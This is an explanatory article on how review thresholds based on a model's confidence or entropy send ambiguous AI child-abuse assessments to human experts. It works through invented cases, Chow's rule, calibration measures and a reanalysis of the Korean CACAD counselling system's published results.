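# Uncertainty thresholds that send ambiguous AI child-abuse assessments to human experts, and how to set them

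## Why an automated child-abuse assessment needs a "pending" answer

Automated child-abuse assessment uses software to estimate whether a child has suffered abuse, based on the child's account, a case file or a report to the authorities. The simplest programs answer either "abuse" or "no abuse". Others have a third answer, "pending review", which leaves the case to a human professional. The program gives this answer when an uncertainty score passes a set value, called the review threshold. Choosing that value means weighing missed abuse and false accusations against the limited working hours of the professionals who review the cases.

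### Who assesses suspected abuse, and what an error does

The World Health Organization (WHO) fact page *Child maltreatment* defines maltreatment as the abuse and neglect of people under 18 by someone in a position of responsibility, trust or power over them. It lists four types: physical abuse, sexual abuse, emotional (or psychological) abuse, and neglect. In the United States, neglect accounted for 65.4% of victims in 2024, physical abuse for 15.7% and sexual abuse for 7.7%, according to the Child Welfare League of America's summary *The Nation's Children* (2026). These figures cover only the cases that agencies recorded. WHO says maltreatment is often hidden and only a fraction of victims ever get help from official services.

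In the United States, hotline screeners are usually the first people to assess a suspicion. Child protection agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024, "screened in" 47.1% of them for a response, and counted 532,228 children as victims, according to federal data reported in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). (CWLA gives a lower referral total, 4.09 million, with the same number of victims.) *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine in one Colorado county. A supervisor sends the most urgent referrals straight to investigation. A team reviews the rest the next day and spends five to ten minutes on each, mostly on details of the case such as the child's age, any criminal record among the adults, and whether the child has a trusted adult nearby. The team decides after a minute or two of discussion.

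Hospital teams start from injuries and medical records. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* (Moon, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier programs that searched X-rays, clinical notes and emergency-room records for signs of physical abuse. Counsellors work more slowly because they talk to the children. The paper reports that each counsellor in South Korea carried an average of 76 cases a month in 2020, compared with 15 in the United States in 2021. Moon and colleagues built a counselling program that can mark a session "pending review".

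All of these people can miss abuse or raise a false alarm. Missed abuse prolongs a child's suffering and occasionally ends in death. Zytek and colleagues point to children whom callers had referred several times but no team ever screened in. A false alarm brings investigators into a family where nothing happened. The parents and the child may suffer long-term distress, and the parents may also lose money, work and social standing. False alarms are common at the screening stage. Investigators found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of the US referrals that screeners passed on in 2018.

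A program that can only answer "abuse" or "no abuse" must choose one even when its probability for that answer is barely above one half. A third answer, "pending", would send these cases to a human expert. The argument for it is that the program errs most on these cases and an expert might do better. Whether this is true depends on the probabilities the program produces.

### Ten invented cases

Suppose a program reads ten children's accounts and gives each a probability of abuse. It answers "abuse" above 0.5 and "no abuse" below. Later the facts come out. (All ten cases are made up, and ten is far too few to judge a real system.)

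| Case | Probability of abuse | Answer | Confidence | Entropy | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | abuse | 0.98 | 0.098 | abuse |
| 2 | 0.95 | abuse | 0.95 | 0.199 | abuse |
| 3 | 0.90 | abuse | 0.90 | 0.325 | abuse |
| 4 | 0.70 | abuse | 0.70 | 0.611 | no abuse |
| 5 | 0.55 | abuse | 0.55 | 0.688 | abuse |
| 6 | 0.40 | no abuse | 0.60 | 0.673 | abuse |
| 7 | 0.15 | no abuse | 0.85 | 0.423 | no abuse |
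| 8 | 0.10 | no abuse | 0.90 | 0.325 | no abuse |
| 9 | 0.05 | no abuse | 0.95 | 0.199 | abuse |
| 10 | 0.02 | no abuse | 0.98 | 0.098 | no abuse |

Seven answers are right. Case 4 is a false alarm, and cases 6 and 9 are missed abuse.

*Confidence* is the probability the program assigns to the answer it chose. For case 6, it gave abuse a probability of 0.40 and answered "no abuse", so its confidence is 0.60. With two possible answers, confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

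*Entropy* measures how evenly the probability spreads over the possible answers. For a yes/no answer with probability $p$ of abuse it is

$$H(p) = -\,p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Case 6 gives 0.367 + 0.307, or about 0.673. At $p = 0.5$ both terms equal 0.3466 and the sum is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. That is the maximum: the slope of the curve is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is positive below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. At $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ entropy is zero.

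For a yes/no answer, entropy and confidence rank cases in the same order, so a threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on the other. For example, confidence below 0.80 is equivalent to entropy above 0.500. The two measures can rank cases differently only when there are three or more possible answers. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

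Thresholds also don't carry over from one task to another. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, had a program sort short stretches of sleep into five stages and flagged those with an entropy above 1 bit. One bit equals 0.693 in natural logarithms, and it is the entropy when two stages are equally likely and the other three are ruled out. In a yes/no assessment, that cut-off would flag nothing, because entropy can't exceed 1 bit when there are only two possible answers.

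*Calibration* is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. The program is overconfident: its ten confidences average 0.836, but it was right in only 70% of cases. In the six cases with a confidence of 0.90 or more, the average is 0.943 and five answers (83%) are right. In the other four, the average is 0.675 and half the answers are right. The order of the confidences is still useful, because the more confident group does better. That is enough for a threshold that only has to separate better from worse cases, but a threshold calculated from the probabilities themselves needs them to be well calibrated.

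*Coverage* is the share of cases the program decides without a human, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. Here is what happens to the ten cases as the confidence threshold rises:

| Pending if confidence is below | Cases pending | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 0 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
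| 0.92 | 6 | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.96 | 8 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Selective risk is usually expected to fall as coverage falls. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that can abstain, treats accuracy and coverage as competing goals and both extremes as useless in practice. The step from no threshold to 0.80 fits the pattern: three cases go to a reviewer, two of them are errors, and the error rate halves. Raising the threshold to 0.92 breaks the pattern. It sends the reviewer three more cases, all of which the program had right, so the error rate rises because the one remaining error is now among fewer decided cases. That error is case 9, an abused child to whom the program gave a 5% probability of abuse. Because the program was so overconfident, catching this error takes a threshold so high that reviewers read eight cases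 out of ten.

Selective risk also weights all errors equally. At 0.80, the one remaining error is a missed case of abuse, which most people would consider worse than a false alarm. A threshold can reflect this only if someone assigns separate weights to the two kinds of error.

### Two reasons for doubt, and what a reviewer can do about each

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives four causes of a middling probability and sorts them into two kinds, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity can come from overlapping categories or wrong labels in the training examples. A case is novel if it is rare or comes from a different population than the training data.

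A program may have too little data to judge a case that is unlike any in its training records, such as a child's account of being threatened over a video that someone filmed of her. A "pending" answer helps here because it sends the case to a reviewer with relevant experience. A counsellor who has dealt with online blackmail may be able to settle the matter from the same transcript. Adding similar cases to the training records would also help over time.

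Ambiguous cases are harder to resolve. For example, a child may mention that there was no dinner on some evenings, but the transcript doesn't show whether this happened twice or every week. An experienced counsellor who reads only the transcript will hesitate too. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training data does not remove this ambiguity, because the information needed to decide between the two answers may be missing from the input. That information has to come from another interview, a home visit or a medical examination.

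Sometimes an assessment depends on a single missing fact. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark that compares language models with clinical experts on Reddit posts, includes a post about past sexual harassment between two minors, one aged 7 and the other 11 or 12. The experts classed it as harassment between peers, but versions of GPT and Claude both added the label "child abuse". The experts' criteria for that label require sufficient information about the perpetrator's age or an imbalance of power, as well as a young victim. If such a post left out the ages, a human reviewer would have no better basis for an answer than the model, but the reviewer, unlike the model, could ask for them.

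The sleep study gives a rough idea of how much human review helps when the reviewers are unsure too. Kang and colleagues compared the program's staging of 20 recordings with a reference scoring, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a reviewer had corrected every flagged stretch perfectly, the median kappa would have risen from 0.55 to 0.85. With real reviewers, agreement rose in 11 recordings, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 7, in one of them from 0.55 to 0.15. The program tended to be unsure about the same distinctions that human scorers find difficult, such as telling waking from the lightest sleep. When the researchers counted review only where the doubt was between clinically important stages, no recording came out worse than with the program alone. Sleep staging is very different from child protection, but in both, sending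 a case to a human should help to the extent that the human can tell the answers apart.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of language models applied to child-welfare casework, warns that the field often lacks a clear ground truth. Training labels have the same problem where doctors define abuse differently, as *Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse* (2016) found among Dutch paediatricians.

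The uncertainty score usually doesn't show which kind of doubt is present. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a model which learns only the boundary between categories has no measure of how familiar a case is. It can therefore give a strange case a confidence of 0.95, which is one way a result like case 9 can occur. So a threshold on confidence or entropy mainly catches ambiguous cases, and ambiguity is the kind of doubt that a reviewer with the same transcript is least able to resolve.

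Some methods distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike any in the data. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction, which tests each possible answer against past cases and keeps every answer that does not look too unusual. If only one answer remains, the program gives it. If both remain, the case is ambiguous. If neither remains, the case resembles nothing in the data. This distinction would help a child protection office decide whether to send the file to a specialist or arrange another conversation with the child.

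### Uncertainty is not risk

Cases 2 and 9 have the same entropy, 0.199, although the program puts the chance of abuse at 95% in case 2 and 5% in case 9. A score of 95% means high risk but low uncertainty, while uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where the risk is middling. Staff who sort the ten cases by risk therefore begin with cases 1, 2 and 3, but sorting by uncertainty puts cases 5, 6 and 4 first.

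Ranking cases by risk shows where a child may need protection soonest, while ranking them by uncertainty shows where the program's answer is least reliable. People still need to act on a case the program decides with 98% confidence, but they do not need to work out the answer themselves.

Risk is easily confused with uncertainty because many child-protection tools produce only a risk score. The Colorado tool that Zytek and colleagues studied uses 461 items of information, such as the ages of the child and parents and earlier referrals, to predict how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, with higher numbers meaning higher predicted risk. The score does not show how sure the model is, so a 10 does not mean that the case needs a second opinion. The tool also predicts removal from home, which is related to abuse but not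 the same thing.

### Chow's rule

The oldest principle for deciding when to refer a case comes from machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading a smudged character as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns weights in advance to errors, rejections and correct readings, and the best machine has the lowest expected total. In 1970, Chow gave a general account of how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the weighted model to the 1970 paper, although the 1957 paper already includes the weights.

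In its simplest form the rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. Let an error cost 1 and a review cost $c$. The expected cost of deciding is the probability that the answer is wrong, which is 1 minus the confidence. So the program should refer whenever

$$1 - \text{confidence} > c$$

For a yes/no answer, this sets a middle range of probabilities for referral. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of $c = 0.2$, where the program answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and refers anything in between.

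Setting $c$ at 0.2 treats one error as being as bad as five reviews. In case 6 the program's confidence is 0.60, so deciding carries an expected loss of 0.40 × 5 = 2 reviews. A referral takes only one, so the case goes to a reviewer. In case 2 the expected loss from deciding is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 reviews, so the program decides. Of the ten cases, the rule refers 4, 5 and 6, the same three as the 0.80 threshold above. If $c$ is above 0.5, the rule refers nothing, because the program's estimated chance of error in a yes/no answer never exceeds one half.

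That calculation is the weak point. Case 9 has the same confidence as case 2, so the rule leaves it to the program, which misses the abuse. Across the six most confident cases, the program's probabilities imply an average expected cost of about 0.28 reviews per decision, but the actual error rate of one in six gives 0.83. The rule minimises expected cost only if the probabilities are calibrated. This simple form also assumes that every review has the same fixed cost and reaches the right answer, and that missed abuse and a false alarm are equally serious.

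## How a Korean counselling system measures its own uncertainty

CACAD (Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Child Abuse Detection) is a Korean counselling program developed by Moon and colleagues. Its "pending review" answer helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The researchers tested two language models that were almost equally accurate and chose the one whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

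### From the interview to four labels

CACAD first interviews the child in writing. A language model (EXAONE 3.5, from LG AI Research) asks about neglect, emotional abuse, physical abuse and sexual abuse, one at a time. If a reply is vague or very short, such as "I don't know", the model asks a follow-up question. If the reply is sufficient, a smaller model picks the next topic from a list of 41, which Moon and colleagues drew from human counsellors' questions. Another small model checks each question before the child sees it and blocks those that suggest an answer, blame the child or ignore the child's feelings.

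After the interview, a different language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the whole transcript. The researchers had trained it further for this task on transcripts with known answers. It gives a yes/no label and a probability for each of four types of abuse. The output 0, 1, 0, 0 means only emotional abuse. If any label is too uncertain, the whole session becomes pending and goes to a counsellor. The rule allows for children who suffer several types of abuse at once.

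The least certain label decides whether a session becomes pending, so the rule can flag one session and miss another that is more likely to contain an error. With a threshold of 0.90, a session with confidences of 0.89, 1, 1 and 1 becomes pending, and its chance of an error is 11%. A session with 0.95 on all four labels does not become pending, although its chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, if the errors are independent. An office that wants every label in a session to be right could multiply the four confidences and set the threshold on the product instead.

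Moon and colleagues tested the interviewing and labelling models separately. Three experts played the part of a child and rated their conversations with the first model. The researchers tested the second on transcripts of interviews by human professionals. Neither test shows how accurately the second model would label an interview conducted by the first, or how well either would work with a real child who resists or answers in fragments.

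### How severity scores became yes/no labels

The transcripts come from a public Korean dataset described in *Developing child counseling data for AI learning and counseling tools for screening children at risk* (Kim, Kwak and Sim, 2025). Kim, Kwak and Sim trained 26 clinical psychologists to use a standard interview, gathered records of 3,596 children and checked how well the psychologists' ratings agreed. Moon and colleagues dropped the records with missing data and kept 3,205, each from a different child. They used 2,564 for training, 320 for choosing the best version of each model and 321 for the final test.

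The original records rate each type of abuse from 0 to 10. Moon and colleagues counted scores of at least 4 for neglect and at least 5 for the other three types as "abuse". A physical-abuse score of 4 therefore counts as "no abuse", while 5 and 10 both count as "abuse". One child with a 4 had suffered violence from the father but was in a stable condition by the time of the interview. In another record, the interviewer suspected sexual abuse but found the circumstances unclear and so gave a 6, which makes the reference answer "abuse".

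"Pending" would be the best answer for these borderline children, but the reference answers have no such category. If a model gives a probability of 0.55 to a child with a score of 4, this counts as a false alarm, even though the interviewer also had doubts. Training on these labels also pushes a model towards certainty where the professionals were unsure.

The cut-offs also cause a problem with past abuse. Some low scores were given to abuse that had ended because the child was now in a safe place, but the model's instructions ask whether abuse has occurred. A model could therefore read such a transcript correctly and still give the "wrong" label. Moon and colleagues do not say how many test sessions were close to a cut-off, so it is hard to tell how many errors are of this kind.

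### Detection results

Accuracy alone gives little reason to choose Qwen. Its exact match, the share of sessions in which all four labels are correct, was 0.907 (291 sessions), compared with 0.903 (290) for Polyglot-Ko-5.8B, a Korean model from the research group EleutherAI. Always answering "no abuse" would score 0.533, because 171 of the 321 children had no abuse label. GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in its instructions and no tuning, scored 0.891. KLUE-BERT-base, a much smaller Korean model, also scored 0.891 and took 0.015 seconds, compared with 3.94 for Qwen.

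The published rates for each type of abuse convert into these counts:

| Type of abuse | Abused children in the test set | Qwen: missed | Qwen: false alarms | Polyglot: missed | Polyglot: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 41 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional | 96 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Physical | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Sexual | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall is the share of abused children whom the model labels correctly. For Qwen it was 87.8% for neglect, 89.6% for emotional abuse, 98.5% for physical abuse and 100% for sexual abuse. Polyglot missed fewer cases than Qwen overall (12 against 16) but raised more false alarms (21 against 15). Exact match does not show this difference because it treats both kinds of error alike. Qwen's 31 wrong labels fall in 30 sessions, so in all but one of those sessions the threshold has to catch a single wrong label.

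The perfect result for sexual abuse comes from 33 children. A model that misses 9% of cases would still find all 33 about one time in twenty. When Moon and colleagues repeated the training and testing on five different splits of the data, Qwen's recall for sexual abuse was 98.3%. They explain that these cases were easy because counsellors had asked direct questions about physical and sexual abuse, and the children mostly answered yes or no. Signs of neglect and emotional abuse were less direct and depended more on context.

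### Confidence and entropy give the same ranking

Moon and colleagues let counsellors choose between two uncertainty scores, confidence (which they call maximum softmax probability) and entropy. Both start from the raw scores that the model gives to the two answers. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. If $d$ is the raw score for "abuse" minus the raw score for "no abuse", the probability of abuse is

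$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A $d$ of 0 gives 0.5, a $d$ of 3 gives 0.953 and a $d$ of −3 gives 0.047. Confidence therefore depends only on the size of $d$, not its sign.

Confidence and entropy rank yes/no labels in the same order, so the label with the lowest confidence in a session also has the highest entropy. The two scores therefore rank whole sessions in the same order too.

The published results fit this. For Qwen, a confidence threshold of 0.988 and an entropy threshold of 0.066 each leave 100 sessions pending, and a confidence of 0.988 converts to an entropy of 0.065. Entropy appears to do better at strict thresholds, where eliminating errors among the remaining sessions leaves 172 pending, compared with 181 for confidence. But that entropy threshold, 0.0205, is equivalent to a confidence of about 0.997, which Moon and colleagues did not test because their confidence thresholds go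 from 0.9965 straight to 0.998.

One pair of results seems to contradict the rule. With 120 sessions pending, exact match is 0.988 under the confidence threshold and 0.978 under the entropy threshold. The lower figure is probably a misprint, because the corresponding results for imperfect counsellors are the same under both thresholds, and only 0.988 is consistent with them.

### Nine errors that no threshold can catch

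Polyglot gives most sessions no measurable uncertainty. Its strictest entropy threshold makes a session pending if its entropy is above zero, which is true of 66 of the 321 sessions. The other 255 have an entropy that prints as 0.0000. If counsellors correct all 66 pending sessions, exact match rises to 0.972, or 312 sessions, so the remaining nine errors must be among the 255.

These nine are overconfident errors, and they make up 29% of Polyglot's 31 wrong sessions. Since all 255 sessions have the same score, a threshold sends either all of them to a counsellor or none. The invented table of ten cases was different because a very strict threshold could at least separate case 9 from the two most confident answers.

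The choice between confidence and entropy does matter at this extreme. Only 42 Polyglot sessions become pending under the highest confidence threshold, but 66 do under the entropy threshold. Rounding probably explains the gap, because computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1. A confidence can therefore round to exactly 1 while the entropy is still slightly above 0.

Moon and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that Polyglot gains little from a threshold. With 66 sessions pending, it leaves nine errors, while Qwen leaves 15 with 60 pending and 12 with 80 pending, so Polyglot does better at this workload. But an office using Polyglot would have to review every session to get below nine errors, whereas one using Qwen can keep tightening the threshold until no errors remain. That is a good reason to prefer Qwen when a single missed case may leave a child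 in danger.

### Why calibration measures miss the difference

Moon and colleagues also measured how well each model was calibrated. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

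Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. In the invented table, the six most confident cases have a gap of 0.943 − 0.833 = 0.110 and the other four have a gap of 0.675 − 0.500 = 0.175. ECE is 0.6 × 0.110 + 0.4 × 0.175, or 0.136.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability of abuse and the truth, with abuse counted as 1 and no abuse as 0. For the ten invented cases it is 0.200, and case 9 accounts for almost half of that because its squared difference, $(0.05-1)^2$, is 0.9025. Giving every case a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. Lower is better on both measures.

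The published figures for the two models are as follows, with the share of wrong labels added for comparison:

| Type of abuse | Qwen: ECE | Polyglot: ECE | Qwen: Brier | Polyglot: Brier | Qwen: wrong labels | Polyglot: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0.0235 | 0.0235 | 0.0251 | 0.0231 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | 0.0392 | 0.0614 | 0.0458 | 0.0613 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Physical | 0.0133 | 0.0160 | 0.0152 | 0.0140 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
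| Sexual | 0.0011 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0% | 0% |

Moon and colleagues write that Qwen has lower ECE and Brier scores in most categories. The table does not support this. Qwen's ECE is lower in two categories, equal in one and higher in one. Its Brier score is lower only for emotional abuse. (For sexual abuse both Brier scores are tiny, but Polyglot's is the smaller.)

The table shows Polyglot's overconfidence in another way. If a model gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate. For the Brier score, this is because each wrong answer adds 1 to the sum of squares and each right answer adds nothing. Polyglot's scores are very close to its error rate. For emotional abuse, its error rate is 0.062, its ECE 0.0614 and its Brier score 0.0613. A model whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 can therefore look well calibrated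 on both measures just by being right most of the time.

Even perfect calibration would not guarantee a useful threshold. Two models could each get 90 of 100 cases right and have an ECE of zero. The first gives every case a confidence of 0.90. The second gives 80 cases a confidence of 1.00 and gets them all right, and gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.50 and gets half of them right. A counsellor who reviews those 20 cases sees all ten of the second model's errors, but the first model's confidences are all the same, so they can't be used to choose which cases to review.

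An average over all answers can also hide a problem with one kind of answer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the answer the model chose, from classwise calibration, which requires the probabilities to be right for each possible answer separately. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95. Ninety are "no abuse", all correct, and ten are "abuse", of which five are correct. The model's overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence, but half of its "abuse" answers are wrong.

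The *area under the risk-coverage curve* measures the ranking directly. It is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, from deciding only the most confident case to deciding every case. Moon and colleagues report an area of 0.021 for Qwen and 0.090 for Polyglot. If a model's confidences were unrelated to its errors, the area would roughly equal its overall error rate, which is 0.093 for Qwen and 0.097 for Polyglot. If all its errors were at the bottom of the ranking, the area would be around 0.005.

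By this measure Polyglot's ranking is hardly better than chance, which is odd because its 66 least certain sessions contain 22 of its 31 errors. Sending those sessions to counsellors lowers the error rate among the rest to 3.5%. A rough recalculation from the published thresholds gives an area of about 0.024 for Qwen, close to the reported figure, but only about 0.042 for Polyglot if its 255 tied sessions are in random order. Polyglot's area could be anywhere from about 0.015 to 0.136, depending on where the nine errors fall among the tied sessions. Moon and colleagues do not say how they ordered these sessions. Qwen's ranking is probably better, but by less than the difference between the two reported figures.

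### Why tuned models become so certain

The usual training method pushes a model towards extreme probabilities. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for each training example is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 at $q = 0.9$, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Once the model answers an example correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the model's confidence, and the loss reaches zero only at complete certainty. Moon and colleagues ran each language model through the training data 20 or 30 times, which gave training many opportunities to raise the model's confidence.

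Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tracked accuracy and confidence in Meta's language model Llama3-8B while tuning it on multiple-choice questions. On questions the model could already answer before tuning, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept climbing. Average confidence on these questions ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. On questions that were new to the model, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence was clearly lower for wrong answers.

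This explanation fits Polyglot badly. Before tuning, Polyglot had an exact match of 0.533 on the counselling data, the same score as always answering "no abuse", so the task was new to it. Qwen already scored 0.645. By Wang and colleagues' explanation, Polyglot should have ended up with a better spread of confidences than Qwen, but Qwen's was better.

Part of the difference may come from the details of training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured several confidence scores after each of ten passes through the training data. The scores' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones could drop sharply from one pass to the next, by up to 0.29 on the study's measure. Results also differed between training runs with different random seeds. Moon and colleagues report uncertainty results for one final version of each model, so it is unclear whether another run of Qwen would have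 the same useful spread. An office would need to recheck the threshold after any retraining.

Training also affects how well calibrated a model is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that language models start out fairly well calibrated but lose much of that calibration in later training, both when they learn from example answers and when they learn from human ratings. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares the two main ways of tuning a model for a task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, produced higher accuracy but left the models overconfident. Supervised tuning, which uses examples with known answers, improved accuracy less but gave better calibration. CACAD's detection model uses supervised tuning, so it is probably less overconfident than it would be with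 reinforcement learning.

The models in the Korean test are now old. Polyglot-Ko dates from 2023, and Qwen2.5 and the tested version of GPT-4o date from 2024. Moon and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2025, and it appeared in July 2026. A newer model may well label more sessions correctly, but the 2026 findings on reinforcement learning suggest that more accurate models can also be more overconfident, so its confidence would need to be tested separately.

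### What repairs can and cannot do

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which adjusts the probabilities after training by dividing the raw scores by a constant $T$. The developer chooses $T$ on a separate set of cases. With $T = 2$, a $d$ of 6 becomes 3 and the confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.953. This can bring confidence into line with accuracy, which a threshold from Chow's rule requires. But it doesn't change the ranking, because a label with a larger $d$ still has the higher confidence.

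In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that this holds for any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores. At a given coverage, the program decides the same cases and makes the same errors as before. They also tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. It lowered ECE but hardly improved the separation of right from wrong answers. Temperature scaling can slightly reorder some cases when there are many categories, but not when there is a single yes/no label. CACAD has four labels per session. Using a single $T$ for all four would preserve the ranking of sessions, but a separate $T$ for each type of abuse could change which label is the least certain, and therefore the ranking.

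Temperature scaling might still help with Polyglot's ties, if rounding caused them. Raw differences of 18 and 30 both give a confidence that prints as 1.0000. Dividing them by $T = 6$ gives 3 and 5, and the confidences become 0.953 and 0.993. Ranking sessions by their raw differences would give the same order without recalibration. The published figures don't show whether the nine wrong sessions have smaller raw differences than the 246 right ones. If they don't, breaking the ties won't help find the errors.

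An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several models that began training from different random values, can produce a new ranking. If four models give abuse a probability of 1.00 and a fifth gives 0.00, the average is 0.80, which shows uncertainty that was not visible in any single model's output. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 test, an ensemble of five networks improved the ranking more than any other method they compared. Their evidence comes mostly from images, with only preliminary work on language models. Five Qwen models run one after another would need about 20 seconds per transcript, which is acceptable once the interview is over.

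Repeated sampling runs the same model several times on the same input and counts how often the answer changes. It adds little for a yes/no label when the model's probabilities are almost always close to 0 or 1. If the model gives "no abuse" a probability of 0.999999, a hundred samples will almost certainly all be "no abuse". CACAD's detection model also always picks the most probable answer, so without a change of settings it would give the same answer every time. One way to make the runs differ is dropout, which switches off random parts of the model each time. Wang and colleagues used a four-run version as one of their comparison methods.

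Other fixes change how the model is trained. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with something like 0.95, so that complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proposes this for language models whose calibration worsened during tuning. Wang and colleagues apply such a correction only to examples the model already answers well, and leave the training on new material unchanged. In Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary tuning. A lower ECE does not show that the ranking improved, so a child protection office would also want to see how many errors remain at each level of coverage.

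A developer could also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reviews earlier research that found these statements better calibrated than the internal probabilities of models trained to follow instructions. CACAD's detection model outputs only four digits, so it would need a new output format and a new test.

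No method can recover information that the transcript lacks, and an ensemble will not reveal an error that all its members learned from the same labels. Uncertainty estimates may also be less reliable for interviews that differ from the training data. When Rabanser and Papernot tested cancer-detection models on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the models' confidence became a worse guide to their errors. All of CACAD's detection results come from one Korean dataset with one standard interview, so a threshold that works there may let more errors through elsewhere.

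## How many cases the Korean system must send to counsellors

Qwen, the model that CACAD uses for detection, got at least one label wrong in 30 of the 321 test sessions. Moon and colleagues tested how many of these errors counsellors would correct if they took over the least certain sessions. Three of the nine confidence thresholds show the range:

| Confidence threshold | Sessions pending | Pending share | Exact match | Wrong sessions left |
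|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 0 | 0% | 0.907 | 30 |
| 0.86 | 20 | 6.23% | 0.932 | 22 |
| 0.9805 | 81 | 25.23% | 0.963 | 12 |
| 0.998 | 181 | 56.39% | 1.000 | 0 |

Exact match here covers all 321 sessions, whether the program or the counsellors decide them, and every counsellor decision is counted as correct. With entropy, the errors reach zero slightly earlier, at 172 pending sessions (53.58%). Reviewing a quarter of the sessions removes 18 of the 30 errors, and removing the other 12 takes at least another 91 reviews.

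### Errors found in each slice

An office that is considering a stricter threshold needs to know how many errors the extra reviews would find. The published figures allow a reconstruction. At a threshold of 0.9465, 40 sessions are pending and exact match is 0.935, which is 300 of 321 sessions, so 21 are still wrong. At 0.972, 60 are pending and exact match is 0.954, or 306 sessions, so 15 are still wrong. The 20 sessions added between these thresholds must have contained six errors. The same subtraction for every step gives the following slices, starting with the least certain sessions:

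| Sessions, least certain first | Confidence in the least certain label | Wrong sessions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | below 0.86 | 8 | 40% |
| 21–40 | 0.86 to 0.9465 | 1 | 5% |
| 41–60 | 0.9465 to 0.972 | 6 | 30% |
| 61–81 | 0.972 to 0.9805 | 3 | 14% |
| 82–100 | 0.9805 to 0.988 | 3 | 16% |
| 101–120 | 0.988 to 0.9925 | 5 (or 2) | 25% (or 10%) |
| 121–181 | 0.9925 to 0.998 | 4 (or 7) | 7% (or 11%) |
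| 182–321 | 0.998 and above | 0 | 0% |

The alternatives in brackets use the exact match of 0.978 from the entropy results, which conflicts with the 0.988 from the confidence results.

The error rate falls unevenly. This is probably mostly chance, because one or two errors make a large difference in a slice of 20 sessions. The decline is steadier in larger groups. The model was wrong in 40% of the first 20 sessions, 15% to 18% of the next 100, 7% to 11% of the next 61 and none of the rest. If counsellors made no mistakes, they would find one error for every 2.5 reviews in the first group, about every six in the second and every nine to 15 in the third.

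The slices also show why an office shouldn't calculate the threshold from Qwen's own probabilities. In sessions 101 to 120, Qwen's confidence in its least certain label was at least 0.988. That implies at most a 1.2% chance of error per label, or 4.8% per session, since each session has four labels. For sessions 121 to 181, the limit is 3% per session. At those rates, the 81 sessions should have contained about three errors at most, but they contained nine, whichever of the two conflicting figures is right.

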